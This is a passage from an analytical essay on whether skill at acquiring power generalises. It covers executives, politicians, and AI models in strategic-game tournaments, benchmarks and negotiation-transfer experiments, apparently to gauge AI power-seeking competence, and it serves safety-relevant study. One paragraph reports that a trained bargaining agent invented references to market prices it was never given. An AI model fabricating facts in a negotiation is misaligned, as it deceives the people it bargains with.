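Experienced chief executives in the sample had first reached the top at an average age of 46, while first-time chief executives were 50. This gap would appear even if success in one contest had no connection with success in the next, because anyone who already has a second such post by their early fifties must have obtained the first one earlier. The gap therefore doesn't show that people who rise quickly tend to rise again.

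Executives take a personal style with them to new firms, as well as their reputation. Bragaw and Misangyi describe a 2003 study by Marianne Bertrand and Antoinette Schoar, which found that executives tend to repeat the same financial policies, investments and acquisitions at different firms. A consistent style is not the same as a general skill, because an executive who buys competitors at every firm will do well where that is wise and badly elsewhere.

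Research on entrepreneurs, who have to find their own money and customers rather than be appointed by a board, is no clearer. Hamori and Koyuncu cite two studies in which people who had founded companies before did better financially with their ventures, and a third in which founders who had already started more ventures in the same or a closely related industry were more likely to fail.

### Luck, hard jobs and missing failures

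A star's results may fall after a move simply because the star had been lucky, an effect called regression to the mean. Suppose half the variation in analysts' yearly results comes from skill and half from luck. If an analyst finishes one year two standard deviations above average, the best forecast for her next year is one standard deviation above average, even if she stays where she is. Employers tend to poach people just after an outstanding year, so a fair test must compare those who move with equally successful colleagues who stay.

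Regression to the mean is a weaker explanation for the results on chief executives. If a board hires someone whose first company prospered by luck, the second company should on average do about as well as it would under any other chief executive. Regression to the mean can therefore explain why the new hire disappoints, but not why she does worse than a first-time chief executive. Hamori and Koyuncu controlled for each company's earlier profits partly to deal with this effect. That removes the influence of a company's unusually good or bad years before the appointment, but not that of the executive's own lucky years elsewhere.

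Experienced people may also get the harder jobs. In 2011 Eahab Elsaid and colleagues found weaker results at companies that hired former chief executives, and attributed this largely to companies that were already in trouble. Hamori and Koyuncu found no sign of such trouble in their sample, where the companies that hired experienced people had been about as profitable and indebted as the others. But trouble doesn't always show up in the accounts straight away. A board that knows the company's main product will soon be obsolete may look for an experienced leader while profits are still high.

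Hamori and Koyuncu tried to deal with such hidden differences by predicting who would have earlier experience as chief executive from how long each person had worked at the company before taking over and how many companies they had worked for. The predicted experience also went with lower profits. The method works only if these two facts affect profits only through that experience, which is doubtful because someone who has spent 20 years at a company probably knows things about it that affect profits directly.

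Failures can also be missing from the data. A study of people in charge in 2005 misses anyone dismissed in 2004. Unsuccessful chief executives rarely get a comparable second post, and according to research that Hamori and Koyuncu cite, those who find another post usually lead a company about a tenth the size. The people who led a second large company were therefore mostly those whose first had done well, which makes it more striking that they performed no better than first-time chief executives. Because failures are missing, these records also cannot show how often someone who gains power once does so again.

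### From business to politics and from politics to business

A chief executive who moves to another company is still in a fairly similar setting, with a board, a budget and a hierarchy of managers. If skill at acquiring power is general, people who built business empires should also be good at winning elections, and people who rose through a political party should be good at building business empires.

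Some well-known people have moved successfully between business and politics. Silvio Berlusconi became prime minister of Italy in 1994, months after launching his own party, but he owned three national television channels. Mikhail Khodorkovsky went from being an official in the Soviet Communist youth league to controlling the oil company Yukos, but his bank helped to run the auction in which he acquired it. Both men started with advantages that most rivals lacked, so their success is stronger evidence that one form of power can be converted into another than that they had a general skill at gaining power.

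Such advantages don't guarantee success. Michael Bloomberg, who made a fortune selling financial data, spent more than $70 million of his own money to become mayor of New York in 2001. In 2020 he spent about $1 billion seeking the Democratic nomination for president and won only the caucus in American Samoa. Khodorkovsky lost his company and spent ten years in prison after coming into conflict with Vladimir Putin's government. Lists of famous people are also a poor sample, because few people remember the rich candidates who lost in the first round or the party officials who opened a shop and went bankrupt.

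Better comparisons would hold starting advantages constant. In politics, one could compare candidates who founded a business with candidates who inherited one and spent the same amount of their own money. If skill carries over from business to elections, the founders should win more often. After communism, some officials worked in ministries with factories and mines to sell, while others of equal rank worked in ministries with almost nothing to sell. If the skills of party politics also work in business, both groups should have produced tycoons at similar rates. If access to state property mattered instead, nearly all the tycoons should have come from the first group.

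## Comparing AI models across many strategic games

Two people rarely get the same start in two different fields, but researchers can give AI models equal starts as often as they like. A tournament in which the same models play the same set of games is like a rotation design, with models in place of people and games in place of groups and tasks. The model share is the fraction of the variation in results that comes from consistent differences between models across games.

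Researchers can keep a card game fair by dealing each hand twice, with the two players' seats swapped the second time, so that neither player gets better cards overall. Every model also gets the same instruction to win, so the results depend less on inclination than they did in Barnlund's groups.

### Fifty invented betting games

A model that plays poker well may simply have read a great deal about poker. *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) gets around this with a program that generates new two-player betting games. The program combines phases such as betting, auctions and rounds in which both players choose in secret, then picks the deck, the hand sizes and the scoring rules, and writes a rulebook. It then plays each game 2,000 times with random moves and rejects it if, for instance, one seat wins more than 65 percent of the deals that have a winner. Of 12,351 games, 2,000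 passed, and the researchers chose 50 that differed as much as possible in complexity.

One of the 50 games uses only eight cards, the ten, jack, queen and king of two suits. Each player gets three cards and ten chips, and puts three chips into the pot. Certain hands secretly let a player look at one of the opponent's cards. In the first round of betting, a player can stake any number of chips. Before the second round, each player can peek at an opposing card, with a 50 percent risk of losing a chip, and then draws one more card. The two hands now contain all eight cards, so each player can work out what the other holds. If either player has a pair, both then secretly choose to press, hold or bluff, and chips change hands according to the combination of choices. At the end, each hand scores the sum of its ranks, plus three points for a pair of jacks and minus three for each king, so a king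 is worth no more than a ten.

Twelve language models played 40,412 matches, each consisting of a single deal. Nine played one another in April and May 2026. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash joined in September and met only three to five opponents each, so their results are less certain. A model's strength is roughly how many chips it would beat an average member of the field by. GPT-6 Astra ranked first at +0.72, and Llama 3.3 70B, an older model from Meta, ranked last at −2.56. The other ten fell between +0.64 and −0.55.

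The researchers also estimated each model's strength in each game, which gave 600 estimates. They subtracted the variance due to luck and split the rest into a main effect, which is the variance between the models' averages, and an interaction, which is the remainder. The model share is the main effect divided by the sum of the main effect and the interaction.

| | All twelve models | Without Llama 3.3 70B |
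|---|---|---|
| Main effect | 0.76 | 0.19 |
| Interaction | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| Interaction / main effect (before rounding) | 0.34 | 0.65 |
| Model share | 75% | 61% |
| Model share, 95 percent interval | 65–83% | 43–88% |

One very weak model can make skill look more general than it is. If it does badly in every game, it raises the share of variation attributed to general skill without showing whether the other models' skill carries over from one game to another. Llama is so far behind that it accounts for about 70 percent of the squared differences between the models' averages. Removing it cuts the main effect by three quarters but the interaction by only half. The 61 percent share without Llama is therefore a better guide to models of fairly similar strength, but its interval is so wide that the true share could be well under half.

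Many of the human figures still include luck. With luck also left in, the model share is about 62 percent for all twelve models and 39 percent without Llama. Both are well above the 20 percent that Park, Arvey and Tong found for women's leadership roles, but fifty betting games are far more alike than the different parts of a person's life.

Some of the interaction arises because the gap between strong and weak models is wider in some games, not because the models have different talents. A widening gap counts as interaction even if every model keeps its place in the ranking. In the eight hardest games, the best and worst models were 5.6 chips apart, compared with 3.3 over all fifty. Higher stakes explain part of this difference, since the gap widened by 35 percent rather than 70 after the researchers put the stakes on one scale. The formula from item response theory could describe this pattern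 with a single ability θ for each model, if a, which sets how sharply a task separates strong from weak, differed between games.

Shadarevian and colleagues also report that one factor accounts for 38 percent of the variance in a standardized version of the scores. Before the analysis, they subtracted each model's average across the fifty games, which removed any general advantage. The factor therefore reflects how each model's results vary from game to game, not general ability. It ranks the games by how much strong models gain in them and weak ones lose. Games tend to rank high when the best move depends heavily on the hidden cards and on how the rest of the deal unfolds (a correlation of .73).

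A model's score also depends on its opponents. In a simple three-card game, GPT-6 Astra worked out the theoretically correct strategy, which includes bluffing with the lowest card nine times in thirteen. But its opponent, Llama, always called, so GPT-6 Astra lost six chips each time it bluffed. These losses left it almost a chip below average in that game, although it was the best model overall. With only one deal per match and no memory of earlier matches, it couldn't learn that Llama always called and stop bluffing.

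### From card games to a negotiation

The models ranked in a similar order in games that none of them had played before. The researchers generated ten new betting games and predicted each model's strength in them from the original fifty games. The predictions and the results had a rank correlation of .96, a measure that compares only the order of the models. In ten generated card games without betting, the correlation with the original ranking was .83.

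They then built six more games without the program that generates betting games, though on the same underlying software. Ten of the models played all six.

| New game | What players do | Rank correlation with the original ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden Agenda | Steal, peek at and guard cards in pursuit of secret goals | .88 |
| Market Salad | Pick cards from a shared market | .66 |
| Declare Race | Decide when to end the game, sometimes by bluffing | .84 |
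| Board game | Move pieces on a partly hidden map | .79 |
| Market | Compete to sell products over several rounds | .78 |
| Negotiation | Agree a contract on four issues | .82 |
| All six pooled | | .95 |

Much of this agreement comes from a broad division between strong and weak models. A ranking that placed the five strongest models above the five weakest, but ordered each half at random, would still correlate .76 on average with the original. The correlations for single games are close to .76, so none of them alone is good evidence that the order within each half carries over. The pooled correlation of .95 is much better evidence.

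Even the strongest models do better in some games than in others. Claude Fable 5.1 came first in the board game and third in the market but eighth of ten in Hidden Agenda.

Of the six games, the negotiation is closest to an ordinary contest for resources. Stronger models secured more for themselves, and the five weaker models made all but one of the deals in which a player accepted less than it could have had by walking away. The ranking correlated more strongly with a model's own earnings (.82) than with the total value of the deals (.54). With only ten models, this difference could be due to chance, but it fits the distinction between getting resources and using them well.

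Perhaps the ranking reflects general capability and has little to do with strategy in particular. Shadarevian and colleagues tested this with LMArena, a public leaderboard on which people vote for the chatbot answers they prefer. A partial correlation estimates how closely two rankings would agree among models with the same LMArena score. LMArena has a rank correlation of about .72 with both the original ranking and the pooled results from the six new games, so the calculation is

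partial correlation = (0.95 − 0.72 × 0.72) / (1 − 0.72²) ≈ 0.90

The researchers also report a higher figure of .98, but it covers only Hidden Agenda, Market Salad and the board game, the three new games that all ten models had finished when the researchers planned the test. It leaves out the market and the negotiation. The .90 covers all the new games, although its 95 percent interval runs from .34 to 1.00.

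So the tournament measures something that LMArena doesn't. This may still be general capability, because people's votes partly reward a pleasant style and measure careful reasoning poorly. Controlling for mathematics and coding scores would be a stricter test.

The weaker models' mistakes also suggest that the shared skill may be quite basic. More than half of the three weakest models' deficit against the top six came from deals where they held weak hands, and the single error that lost them the most was matching a bet with a weak hand. Llama did particularly badly in games with many possible situations, but more than half of that weakness disappeared once the researchers accounted for the length of the rulebook, which ran to 39,000 characters in some games. Following long instructions and avoiding gross errors would help a model gain power in many settings, but they would also help it with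 tasks unrelated to power, such as filling in a tax return.

### Ten board games with three players

The same kind of agreement appears in commercial board games, which differ from one another more than the invented card games do. In *A Unified Arena for LLM Agents across Diverse Eurogames*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) used ten Eurogames, a German style of board game in which players invest in long-term plans and compete for shared resources. The ten include Carcassonne, where players lay tiles to build a landscape, and Ark Nova, where they develop a zoo. Twelve entrants, each a model combined with a harness, played 480 three-player matches. Three of the nine models entered twice, with different harnesses. An entrant's score was the percentage of opponents it finished ahead of, with half credit for ties.

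The researchers left out each of the ten games in turn, ranked the twelve entrants by their average score in the other nine, and compared that ranking with the one from the omitted game. On average, 83.9 percent of the 66 pairs of entrants, or about 55, were in the same order in both rankings. Kendall's tau, the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in reverse order, averaged .664 after allowing for ties. It would be 0 if the rankings were unrelated. Agreement was lowest for Splendor (.49) and highest for Carcassonne (.86).

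Luck probably causes much of the disagreement. When Zhang and colleagues randomly split the 48 matches of a single game into two halves, the rankings from the two halves agreed at an average tau of only .469. If we apply the variance calculation from the table of three people in three settings to the published scores, the share for a single game is about 68 percent, with luck included. Without the weakest entrant, it is still about 62 percent. This share reflects the model and harness together, and it may be a little high because some models appear twice.

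GPT-5.6 Sol was the strongest model, with an average of about 75 percent and at least 54 percent in every game. GPT-5.6 Terra, from the same family, averaged 50 percent, but it had 79 percent in Brass: Birmingham, a game about industrial investment, and 33 percent in Azul, a game about arranging tiles. No simple label explains Terra's results, because it did well in several economic games but came tenth of twelve in Splendor, which is also about investment.

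The best language models were much more consistent across games than a conventional search program, which simulates up to 1,024 possible continuations before each move and judges moves with scoring rules written separately for each game. The program finished ahead of 83 percent of its opponents in Brass: Birmingham, 75 percent in Azul and none in Wingspan. It played only six matches per game, but the results show that an algorithm can work in every game without being good at all of them.

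### The same model with a different harness

Changing the harness, the software around a model, can affect the model's score as much as changing the game. The table compares Qwen3.8-Max's scores in two harnesses, OpenCode and Qwen Code.

| Game | With OpenCode | With Qwen Code | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Castles of Burgundy | 37.5% | 79.2% | +41.7 |
| Carcassonne | 58.3% | 91.7% | +33.3 |
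| 7 Wonders | 54.2% | 41.7% | −12.5 |
| Ark Nova | 70.8% | 37.5% | −33.3 |

The model scored much higher with Qwen Code in The Castles of Burgundy and much lower with it in Ark Nova, so a test using only one of these games would reach a conclusion that depended on which game it used. But each score comes from just 12 matches, and the versions with and without Qwen Code faced different opponents. Across all ten games, Qwen Code raised the score by an average of 11.9 points (95 percent interval 3.2 to 20.5). It also cost about three times as much per match, although it processed only about 30 percent more text.

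To remove the difference in opponents, Zhang and colleagues ran a smaller experiment of 48 matches in which both versions had the same starting positions, seats and rivals. In Splendor, Qwen3.8-Max scored 33 percent with OpenCode and 92 percent with Qwen Code, and Qwen Code did better in all six matched comparisons. A smaller model, Qwen3.8-Flash, gained only 8 points from the same change. Six comparisons are few, and the Qwen3.8-Max result is no longer statistically significant after correcting for the four combinations of model and game tested (p = 0.125).

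These results resemble those for the stock analysts whose performance fell when they changed employers. A person or a model can easily get credit for help that came from colleagues or a harness. But GPT-5.6 Sol averaged almost the same in both of its harnesses, at 75.4 and 75.6 percent. Its results differed more in individual games. It did 29 points better with one harness in Brass: Birmingham and 21 points better with the other in Century.

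### Video games

Harnesses mattered even more for earlier models. *LMGAME-BENCH* (2025) tested 13 models on six video games, including Tetris, Super Mario Bros and Ace Attorney, a courtroom drama. Without a harness, 40 percent of runs by models that could process images did no better than random moves. When most models score zero, we can't tell from their results whether skill carries over between games. With a harness that described the screen in words and kept a record of past moves, about 87 percent of runs beat random play.

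With this help, OpenAI's o3 came first or joint first in five of the six games. Its predecessor o1 was less consistent. It shared first place in Ace Attorney and came second in Tetris, but scored only 159 points in Candy Crush against 647 for o3. (The researchers ran these two expensive models only once per game.)

The researchers also compared game results with scores on 20 standard tests for eight of the models. Models that did well at Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, tended to score well in mathematics and coding, while those that did well at Ace Attorney tended to score well in language skills. The researchers conclude that each game draws on a different mixture of abilities. Eight models are too few to establish what those abilities are, but the idea is plausible, and it would explain how results in many games could correlate even if no single strategic ability produced them. The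 researchers also found that training on one game improved play in another, which is more direct evidence about transfer than any ranking of models.

A model's familiarity with a game can distort such comparisons. In Ace Attorney, models whose answers resembled published fan transcripts did better, but this advantage disappeared after the researchers disguised the names and reworded the text. *GENSTRAT* largely avoids this problem by using invented games.

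### The general factor in AI benchmarks

AI models that do well on one benchmark, or standard test of ability, tend to do well on very different ones too. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that a single factor accounted for 75 percent of the variance. If a model's success in strategic games also depends mostly on this factor, power competence may be a result of general capability rather than a separate skill.

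A dominant factor can arise without any single underlying ability. In a primary school, children with bigger feet know more words because both foot size and vocabulary increase with age. Similarly, newer AI models usually have more computing power, more data and better training methods than older ones. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, points out that this inflates the correlations, since later models are better than early ones at everything. Size has a similar effect. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) examined 29 models and found that comprehension, the largest of three factors, had a correlation of .70 with the logarithm of model size.

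*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) measured how much release dates matter to the general factor in benchmark scores, using 96 versions of recent models with scores on all twelve benchmarks. Four of those are economic benchmarks, which imitate paid professional work or tasks with several steps and tools. In a three-factor model, the largest factor accounted for 74.5 percent of the variance that the benchmarks shared, and release date explained about half of the variation in that factor. After Zhu removed the effect of release date from every score, the largest factor's share fell by 14.9 points, to about 60 percent. A general factor therefore remains, but a good part of the original one reflected progress over time.

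The economic benchmarks did not form a factor of their own, which is some evidence against a separate ability for making money. Yet three factors predicted a model's score on a missing economic benchmark slightly better than one factor did. The improvement was about 4 percent of the variance in scores, and when Zhu used a different type of prediction method, one factor did better. The three factors also predicted the other eight benchmarks better, so the differences a single factor misses aren't specific to economic tasks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes one such difference, a pattern of strong coding with weak mathematics and vision. It is nicknamed "Claudiness" because it is common in Anthropic's Claude models.

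Krakauer argues that the general factor has weakened as companies have built models specialised for reasoning. On four benchmarks, it accounted for 92 percent of the variance among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 64 percent among those released after September 2024. But the later group had only four models. With so few models, the largest factor across four benchmarks accounts for at least a third of the variance even in random numbers, so the fall to 64 percent is very weak evidence of a trend.

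The warning about release dates also applies to the game tournaments. Llama 3.3 70B was both the weakest and the oldest model in *GENSTRAT*, and neither tournament adjusted for age. If every new model improves at card games, trading and negotiation at once, results will correlate across all three, and rankings can't show whether one skill is improving or twenty. That may hardly matter for predicting the next model's abilities, but it matters a great deal for knowing whether learning to negotiate would make a model better at trading.

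### Coalitions, persuasion, theft and changes to the rules

Chips and victory points are resources only in a narrow sense, because they have no use after the game and a model that wins one deal starts the next with no more than its opponent. Outside such games, power gained early usually makes it easier to gain more, so skill at building on an advantage could be a large part of power competence. So could four other things that these tournaments mostly leave out.

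Coalitions are impossible in a two-player game. The Eurogames had three players who couldn't talk to one another, so two weaker players had no way to agree to hold back the leader. Many real contests for power depend mainly on who joins whom, and a model that plays its own position perfectly might be unable to attract allies.

Persuasion hardly appears either. Players could exchange messages in the *GENSTRAT* negotiation, but elsewhere they influenced each other only through their moves. The strongest models' lead shrank in games where the best move depended more on who the opponent was. Models that reasoned more about their opponents did not win more in such games, but reasoning about their own hands and planning ahead both helped in games that required them. When researchers told GPT-5.4 exactly how a programmed opponent would play, it responded almost perfectly, but it did noticeably worse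 when it had to guess, as someone who wants to lead a party or take over a company usually must.

Models could steal only in games whose rules listed theft as a move, such as Hidden Agenda. The software rejected or replaced any illegal action, so models gained nothing from being good at cheating or at noticing when others cheated.

The players also could not change the rules, choose the referee or decide who was allowed to compete. People with power often do all three, and some gained their power that way. Khodorkovsky's bank, for example, helped run the auction that he won.

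## Training agents in one setting and testing them in others

Tournaments can't show whether learning one game would improve a model's play in another. Researchers need a transfer matrix for that, like the hypothetical one for auctions, alliances and shopkeeping.

The most relevant real matrix comes from Microsoft Research. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model with four billion parameters, to bargain on a user's behalf. Their reinforcement learning method, SocialRL, rewards the model only for the final outcome. Bargaining is a modest way to gain power, but the agent must win money, goods or better terms from an opponent who wants them too.

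### Six kinds of negotiation

In Deal or No Deal, two agents divide some books, hats and balls, and neither knows what the items are worth to the other. CaSiNo is similar, but the agents play campers who divide food, water and firewood and explain why they need them. In Job Interview, a worker and a recruiter negotiate salary, holidays, position, workplace and company, with about 10,000 possible contracts. In Craigslist and Marketplace, the agents bargain over the price of a single item. In Calendar, the agent schedules a meeting for its user with someone whose preferred times conflict with the user's.

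Each negotiation ends with a score from 0 to 1. When the agent is buying something, the score is the share of the bargaining range that it captures:

buyer's score = (highest price − agreed price) / (highest price − lowest price)

In Craigslist, the range runs from the buyer's target price to the listed price. If a seller lists an item at $275 and the buyer's target is $209, the buyer scores 0.5 for a deal at $242 and 1 for a deal at $209 or less. Marketplace uses the two sides' secret limits instead. The Calendar score compares the agreed time with the best and worst times at which both people are free.

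Scores in the other three negotiations need adjusting because some scenarios let both sides do well and others don't. The researchers calculate what each player would get from a fair and efficient deal, then convert the value the player actually obtains into a score using an S-shaped curve that is steepest at that point. An agent that obtains 60 percent of the maximum value scores 0.64 if the fair deal would give it 50 percent, but only 0.44 if the fair deal would give it 70 percent. Failing to reach a deal usually scores 0.

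The researchers trained a separate copy of the model in each environment and tested every copy in all six.

| Trained in | Deal or No Deal | CaSiNo | Craigslist | Job Interview | Calendar | Marketplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.583 | 0.476 | 0.318 | 0.479 | 0.301 | 0.174 |
| Deal or No Deal | 0.656 | 0.491 | 0.282 | 0.481 | 0.370 | 0.150 |
| CaSiNo | 0.597 | 0.503 | 0.309 | 0.463 | 0.331 | 0.168 |
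| Craigslist | 0.564 | 0.494 | 0.583 | 0.447 | 0.266 | 0.491 |
| Job Interview | 0.610 | 0.511 | 0.328 | 0.594 | 0.373 | 0.161 |
| Calendar | 0.607 | 0.474 | 0.167 | 0.311 | 0.540 | 0.172 |
| Marketplace | 0.558 | 0.464 | 0.502 | 0.371 | 0.268 | 0.838 |

Training raised an agent's score by an average of 0.23 in the environment where it was trained, but by only 0.004 in the other environments, where 17 of the 30 scores fell. If the agents had learned a general bargaining skill, nearly all of those scores should have risen.

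The largest gain outside an agent's own environment was in Marketplace, where training on Craigslist raised the score from 0.174 to 0.491. Craigslist also looks like the best training overall, with an average gain of 0.050 in the other five environments. But that average comes entirely from Marketplace:

(−0.019 + 0.018 − 0.032 − 0.035 + 0.317) / 5 = 0.050

Excluding Marketplace, the average for the remaining four is −0.017. Training on Marketplace likewise raised the Craigslist score by 0.184 and lowered the other four scores by an average of 0.045.

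Calendar training lowered scores the most, from 0.318 to 0.167 on Craigslist and from 0.479 to 0.311 on Job Interview. These drops are much larger than the variation between repeated tests of the same agent, which was mostly 0.01 to 0.03. But many of the smaller changes in the table could be noise. Repeated tests also don't measure how much the results would vary if the researchers retrained the agents.

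### What the Craigslist agent learned

The untrained model was a bad haggler. On Craigslist it typically opened by offering its target price, so any concession took it above the target, and it mentioned that target in more than half of its messages as a buyer. With an item listed at $275 and a target of $209, it offered $209 and paid the full $275. The trained agent offered $150, then $165, turned down $250 and settled at $190.

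An agent that has learned on Craigslist to start low and keep its limit secret already knows most of what it needs for Marketplace. The untrained model's first offer there averaged 96 percent of the most it was willing to pay, and 62 percent of its opening messages revealed that limit or its budget.

Reinforcement learning contributed surprisingly little to this transfer. The model rarely made low opening offers on its own, so the researchers first trained it to imitate examples of better bargaining. They report that imitation alone raised the Marketplace score to 0.444. Reinforcement learning on Craigslist then raised the Craigslist score from 0.397 to 0.583, but it added only about 0.05 in Marketplace and lowered the Calendar score from 0.375 to 0.266. So about 85 percent of the most impressive transfer in the matrix came from imitation. The Marketplace agent also started with imitation,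 so part of its gain on Craigslist may come from that too.

The agent learned some dishonest behavior. After imitation, about 30 percent of its messages as a Craigslist buyer referred to market prices or comparable items, although the environment gave it no information about either. Hua and colleagues acknowledge that the agent made up some of these references.

### One agent for all six

The researchers next tried to combine the six skills in one agent by training it in each environment in turn. They used the matrix to choose the order. Calendar came first, so that training in it couldn't damage skills learned later. Craigslist came just before Marketplace, and Job Interview came last because training in other environments tended to erode that skill. They compared this order with a random one and one designed to be bad.

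| Order of training | Average over all six |
|---|---|
| Calendar, CaSiNo, Deal or No Deal, Craigslist, Marketplace, Job Interview | 0.627 |
| Craigslist, Job Interview, Deal or No Deal, CaSiNo, Calendar, Marketplace | about 0.58 |
| Job Interview, Marketplace, Craigslist, Deal or No Deal, CaSiNo, Calendar | 0.562 |

The planned order did best, but the comparison covers only three of the 720 possible orders, apparently with one training run each. Some results also don't fit the reasoning behind that order. All three agents began with the Craigslist imitation training, and from that starting point Calendar training doesn't seem to have lowered Craigslist scores. In a small validation test just after the Calendar stage of the planned order, the agent scored 0.614 on Craigslist. Even the agent that finished with Calendar scored 0.497 on Craigslist, far above the 0.167 in the matrix. The effect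 of training in one setting evidently depends on what the agent has already learned, which a transfer matrix with a single starting point can't show.

In one case, skills also appeared to build on each other. The agent trained in the planned order scored 0.621 on Calendar after Calendar training, then 0.733 after CaSiNo and 0.758 after Deal or No Deal, without any more practice at scheduling. In the final test it scored 0.742, compared with 0.540 for the agent trained only on Calendar. Dividing up goods may teach something useful for choosing a meeting time, and the matrix shows smaller gains in the same direction.

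The combined agent had practised in all six environments, and the researchers didn't test it in a seventh. It would do fairly well throughout a tournament limited to those six, and an observer might credit it with a general negotiating skill. A test in a new environment would show whether it has a general skill or six local ones stored in the same model.

### Narrow specialists and large general models

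Each specialist did about as well in its own environment as three much larger OpenAI models that the researchers hadn't trained. The six specialists' scores there averaged 0.619, compared with 0.625 for GPT-4.1, 0.619 for GPT-5.1 and 0.613 for GPT-5.2. GPT-5.5 did better, averaging 0.708, and scored below a specialist only on Job Interview, by 0.004.

This comparison favors the specialists because it uses a different specialist for each environment but the same GPT model for all six. Individual specialists' average scores across all six environments range from 0.38 for the Calendar specialist to 0.50 for the Marketplace specialist. The Calendar specialist's average is slightly below the untrained model's.

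In this experiment, the large general models were broadly competent at bargaining, and practice at one kind of bargaining didn't produce the same breadth. OpenAI may well have trained the GPT models on negotiations, so they may have had some practice too. Still, their results fit the idea that success in many strategic settings is largely a by-product of general capability.

### Self-play and unfamiliar games

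In self-play, a model learns by playing against copies of itself, so its opponent improves as it does. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base this way on tic-tac-toe, a three-card version of poker and a simple trading negotiation. They then tested it against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on three games it hadn't practised: Snake, Truth and Deception, and a dice game called Pig.

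| Model | Average win rate in the three unfamiliar games |
|---|---|
| Before training | 19% |
| Trained on tic-tac-toe | 69% |
| Trained on poker | 69% |
| Trained on negotiation | 69% |
| Trained on all three | 72% |
| Ordinary instruction-trained model, no self-play | 66% |

Much of the rise from 19 to 72 percent probably came from learning to read the rules and give a valid answer, as the last row suggests, and not from a general strategic skill. That would also explain why three very different games produced almost identical gains. The agents started from a base model, which has learned to continue text but not to follow instructions. Before self-play, it won less often at tic-tac-toe and poker than a program making random moves. Ordinary instruction training also teaches a model to read rules and give valid answers, and self-play's advantage over it was only about 6 points. The instruction-trained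 model was better at the trading negotiation (46 percent) than the agent trained specifically on it (39 percent).

Liu and colleagues argue that each game teaches a distinct skill, and matches between the three specialists give this some support. In Pig, a game of chance, the poker specialist won 92 percent of its matches against the other two, while the negotiation specialist won 1 percent. All three beat Gemini at Pig about 98 percent of the time, so testing them only against Gemini would not have shown this difference.

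Other experiments have tested agents on games more closely related to those in training. In *MARSHAL*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained agents on tic-tac-toe, the same simple poker game and a small version of Hanabi, a cooperative card game. They then tested them on Connect Four, a larger poker game and a larger version of Hanabi. An agent trained on all three games improved by 28.7 percent at the larger poker game and 22.9 percent at the larger Hanabi. This is good evidence of near transfer, because each test game was similar to a training game but harder.

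In the same study, a poker agent trained against a fixed expert scored zero in all five other games, while a poker agent trained by self-play, against a copy of itself, did reasonably well in them. The zeros may mean that the first agent no longer made valid moves, which would be a more basic failure than poor strategy. A tic-tac-toe agent trained against a fixed opponent got better at tic-tac-toe than one trained by self-play but did worse at Hanabi and Connect Four.

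### From games to reasoning tests

Self-play can also improve scores on mathematics and science questions. In *SPIRAL*, self-play on all three games raised the base model's average on eight reasoning tests from 34.0 to 44.5 percent, while imitating 25,000 games played by a stronger model raised it to only 39.7 percent. But models with more prior training gained much less. An instruction-trained Llama model gained 2.0 points, and a model that already specialised in reasoning gained 1.4. Self-play may partly bring out abilities that the base model already had but seldom used.

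*Stratagem* (2026) identifies a further problem with ordinary self-play. It rewards any way of winning, so a trick that works in only one game earns as much credit as a method that would work in many games, such as listing every case and calculating its expected value. The paper proposes giving extra weight to games in which the model reasoned in a way that could apply elsewhere.

Another remedy is to use more games. In *GameSmith*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 26 new two-player games and added them to the three from SPIRAL. They first trained smaller models to imitate a larger one, Qwen3-32B, as it played these games against itself. They compared this training with several controls on 13 reasoning tests.

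| What the smaller model imitated | Qwen3-4B-Base | Mistral-Nemo |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 45.5% | 43.1% |
| The new games, with the reasoning removed | 28.8% | 8.4% |
| Reasoning problems without any games | 60.8% | 53.7% |
| The three SPIRAL games | 60.6% | 42.7% |
| The enlarged set of games | 62.5% | 47.9% |

Most of the improvement in Qwen3-4B-Base came from copying a larger model's reasoning, whether or not that reasoning was about a game. Copying reasoning about the enlarged set of games left its score only 1.7 points higher than copying reasoning about ordinary problems, and left Mistral-Nemo's score 5.8 points lower. Self-play after this copying added 2.4 points for Qwen3-4B-Base and 0.9 for Mistral-Nemo.

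Training on a wider variety of games seems to help. With the amount of training data held constant, going from 4 kinds of game to 23 raised the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base from 59.1 to 63.5 percent. But a model that gets better at mathematics by playing poker hasn't necessarily got better at taking control of anything. These tests measure abilities that may contribute to power competence, but only indirectly.

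### Tools, shopping and household chores

Most AI agents act through tools, such as programs that book flights or move money, so skill with unfamiliar tools would help an agent gain resources in many settings. Hu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *SEAL*, tried to teach this skill by giving the agent more information about its mistakes. In one example, an agent guesses two airport codes, gets an error and concludes that no flight exists. Standard reinforcement learning gives this attempt a score of zero and no explanation. During training, SEAL uses fixed rules to classify each error, adds hints about how to recover from errors of that type, and gives more weight to attempts that contain clear, fixable mistakes. The agent gets no hints during testing.

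| Qwen2.5-7B | Tasks like those in training | BFCL V4 (web search and memory) | τ²-bench (retail, airline and telecom) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 14.0% | 9.2% | 16.1% |
| Standard reinforcement learning | 30.8% | 10.3% | 17.2% |
| SEAL | 40.3% | 12.7% | 20.8% |

Standard training raised scores by almost 17 points on familiar tasks and by about 1 point in each group of unfamiliar domains. SEAL raised them by 26 points on familiar tasks and by 4 or 5 on unfamiliar ones. A larger share of SEAL's gain therefore carried over, perhaps because the agent learned habits that are useful with almost any tool, such as looking up a missing fact before trying again. However, the researchers trained only one agent per condition, and even the best agent failed about four in five unfamiliar tasks.

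Training agents on one task can also make them worse at others. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026), Liu, Guan and colleagues at Meta trained copies of a Llama model, each on one of online shopping, household chores, laboratory tasks or Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. The starting model had already seen examples of all but Sokoban. All 12 scores outside the agents' own training environments fell.

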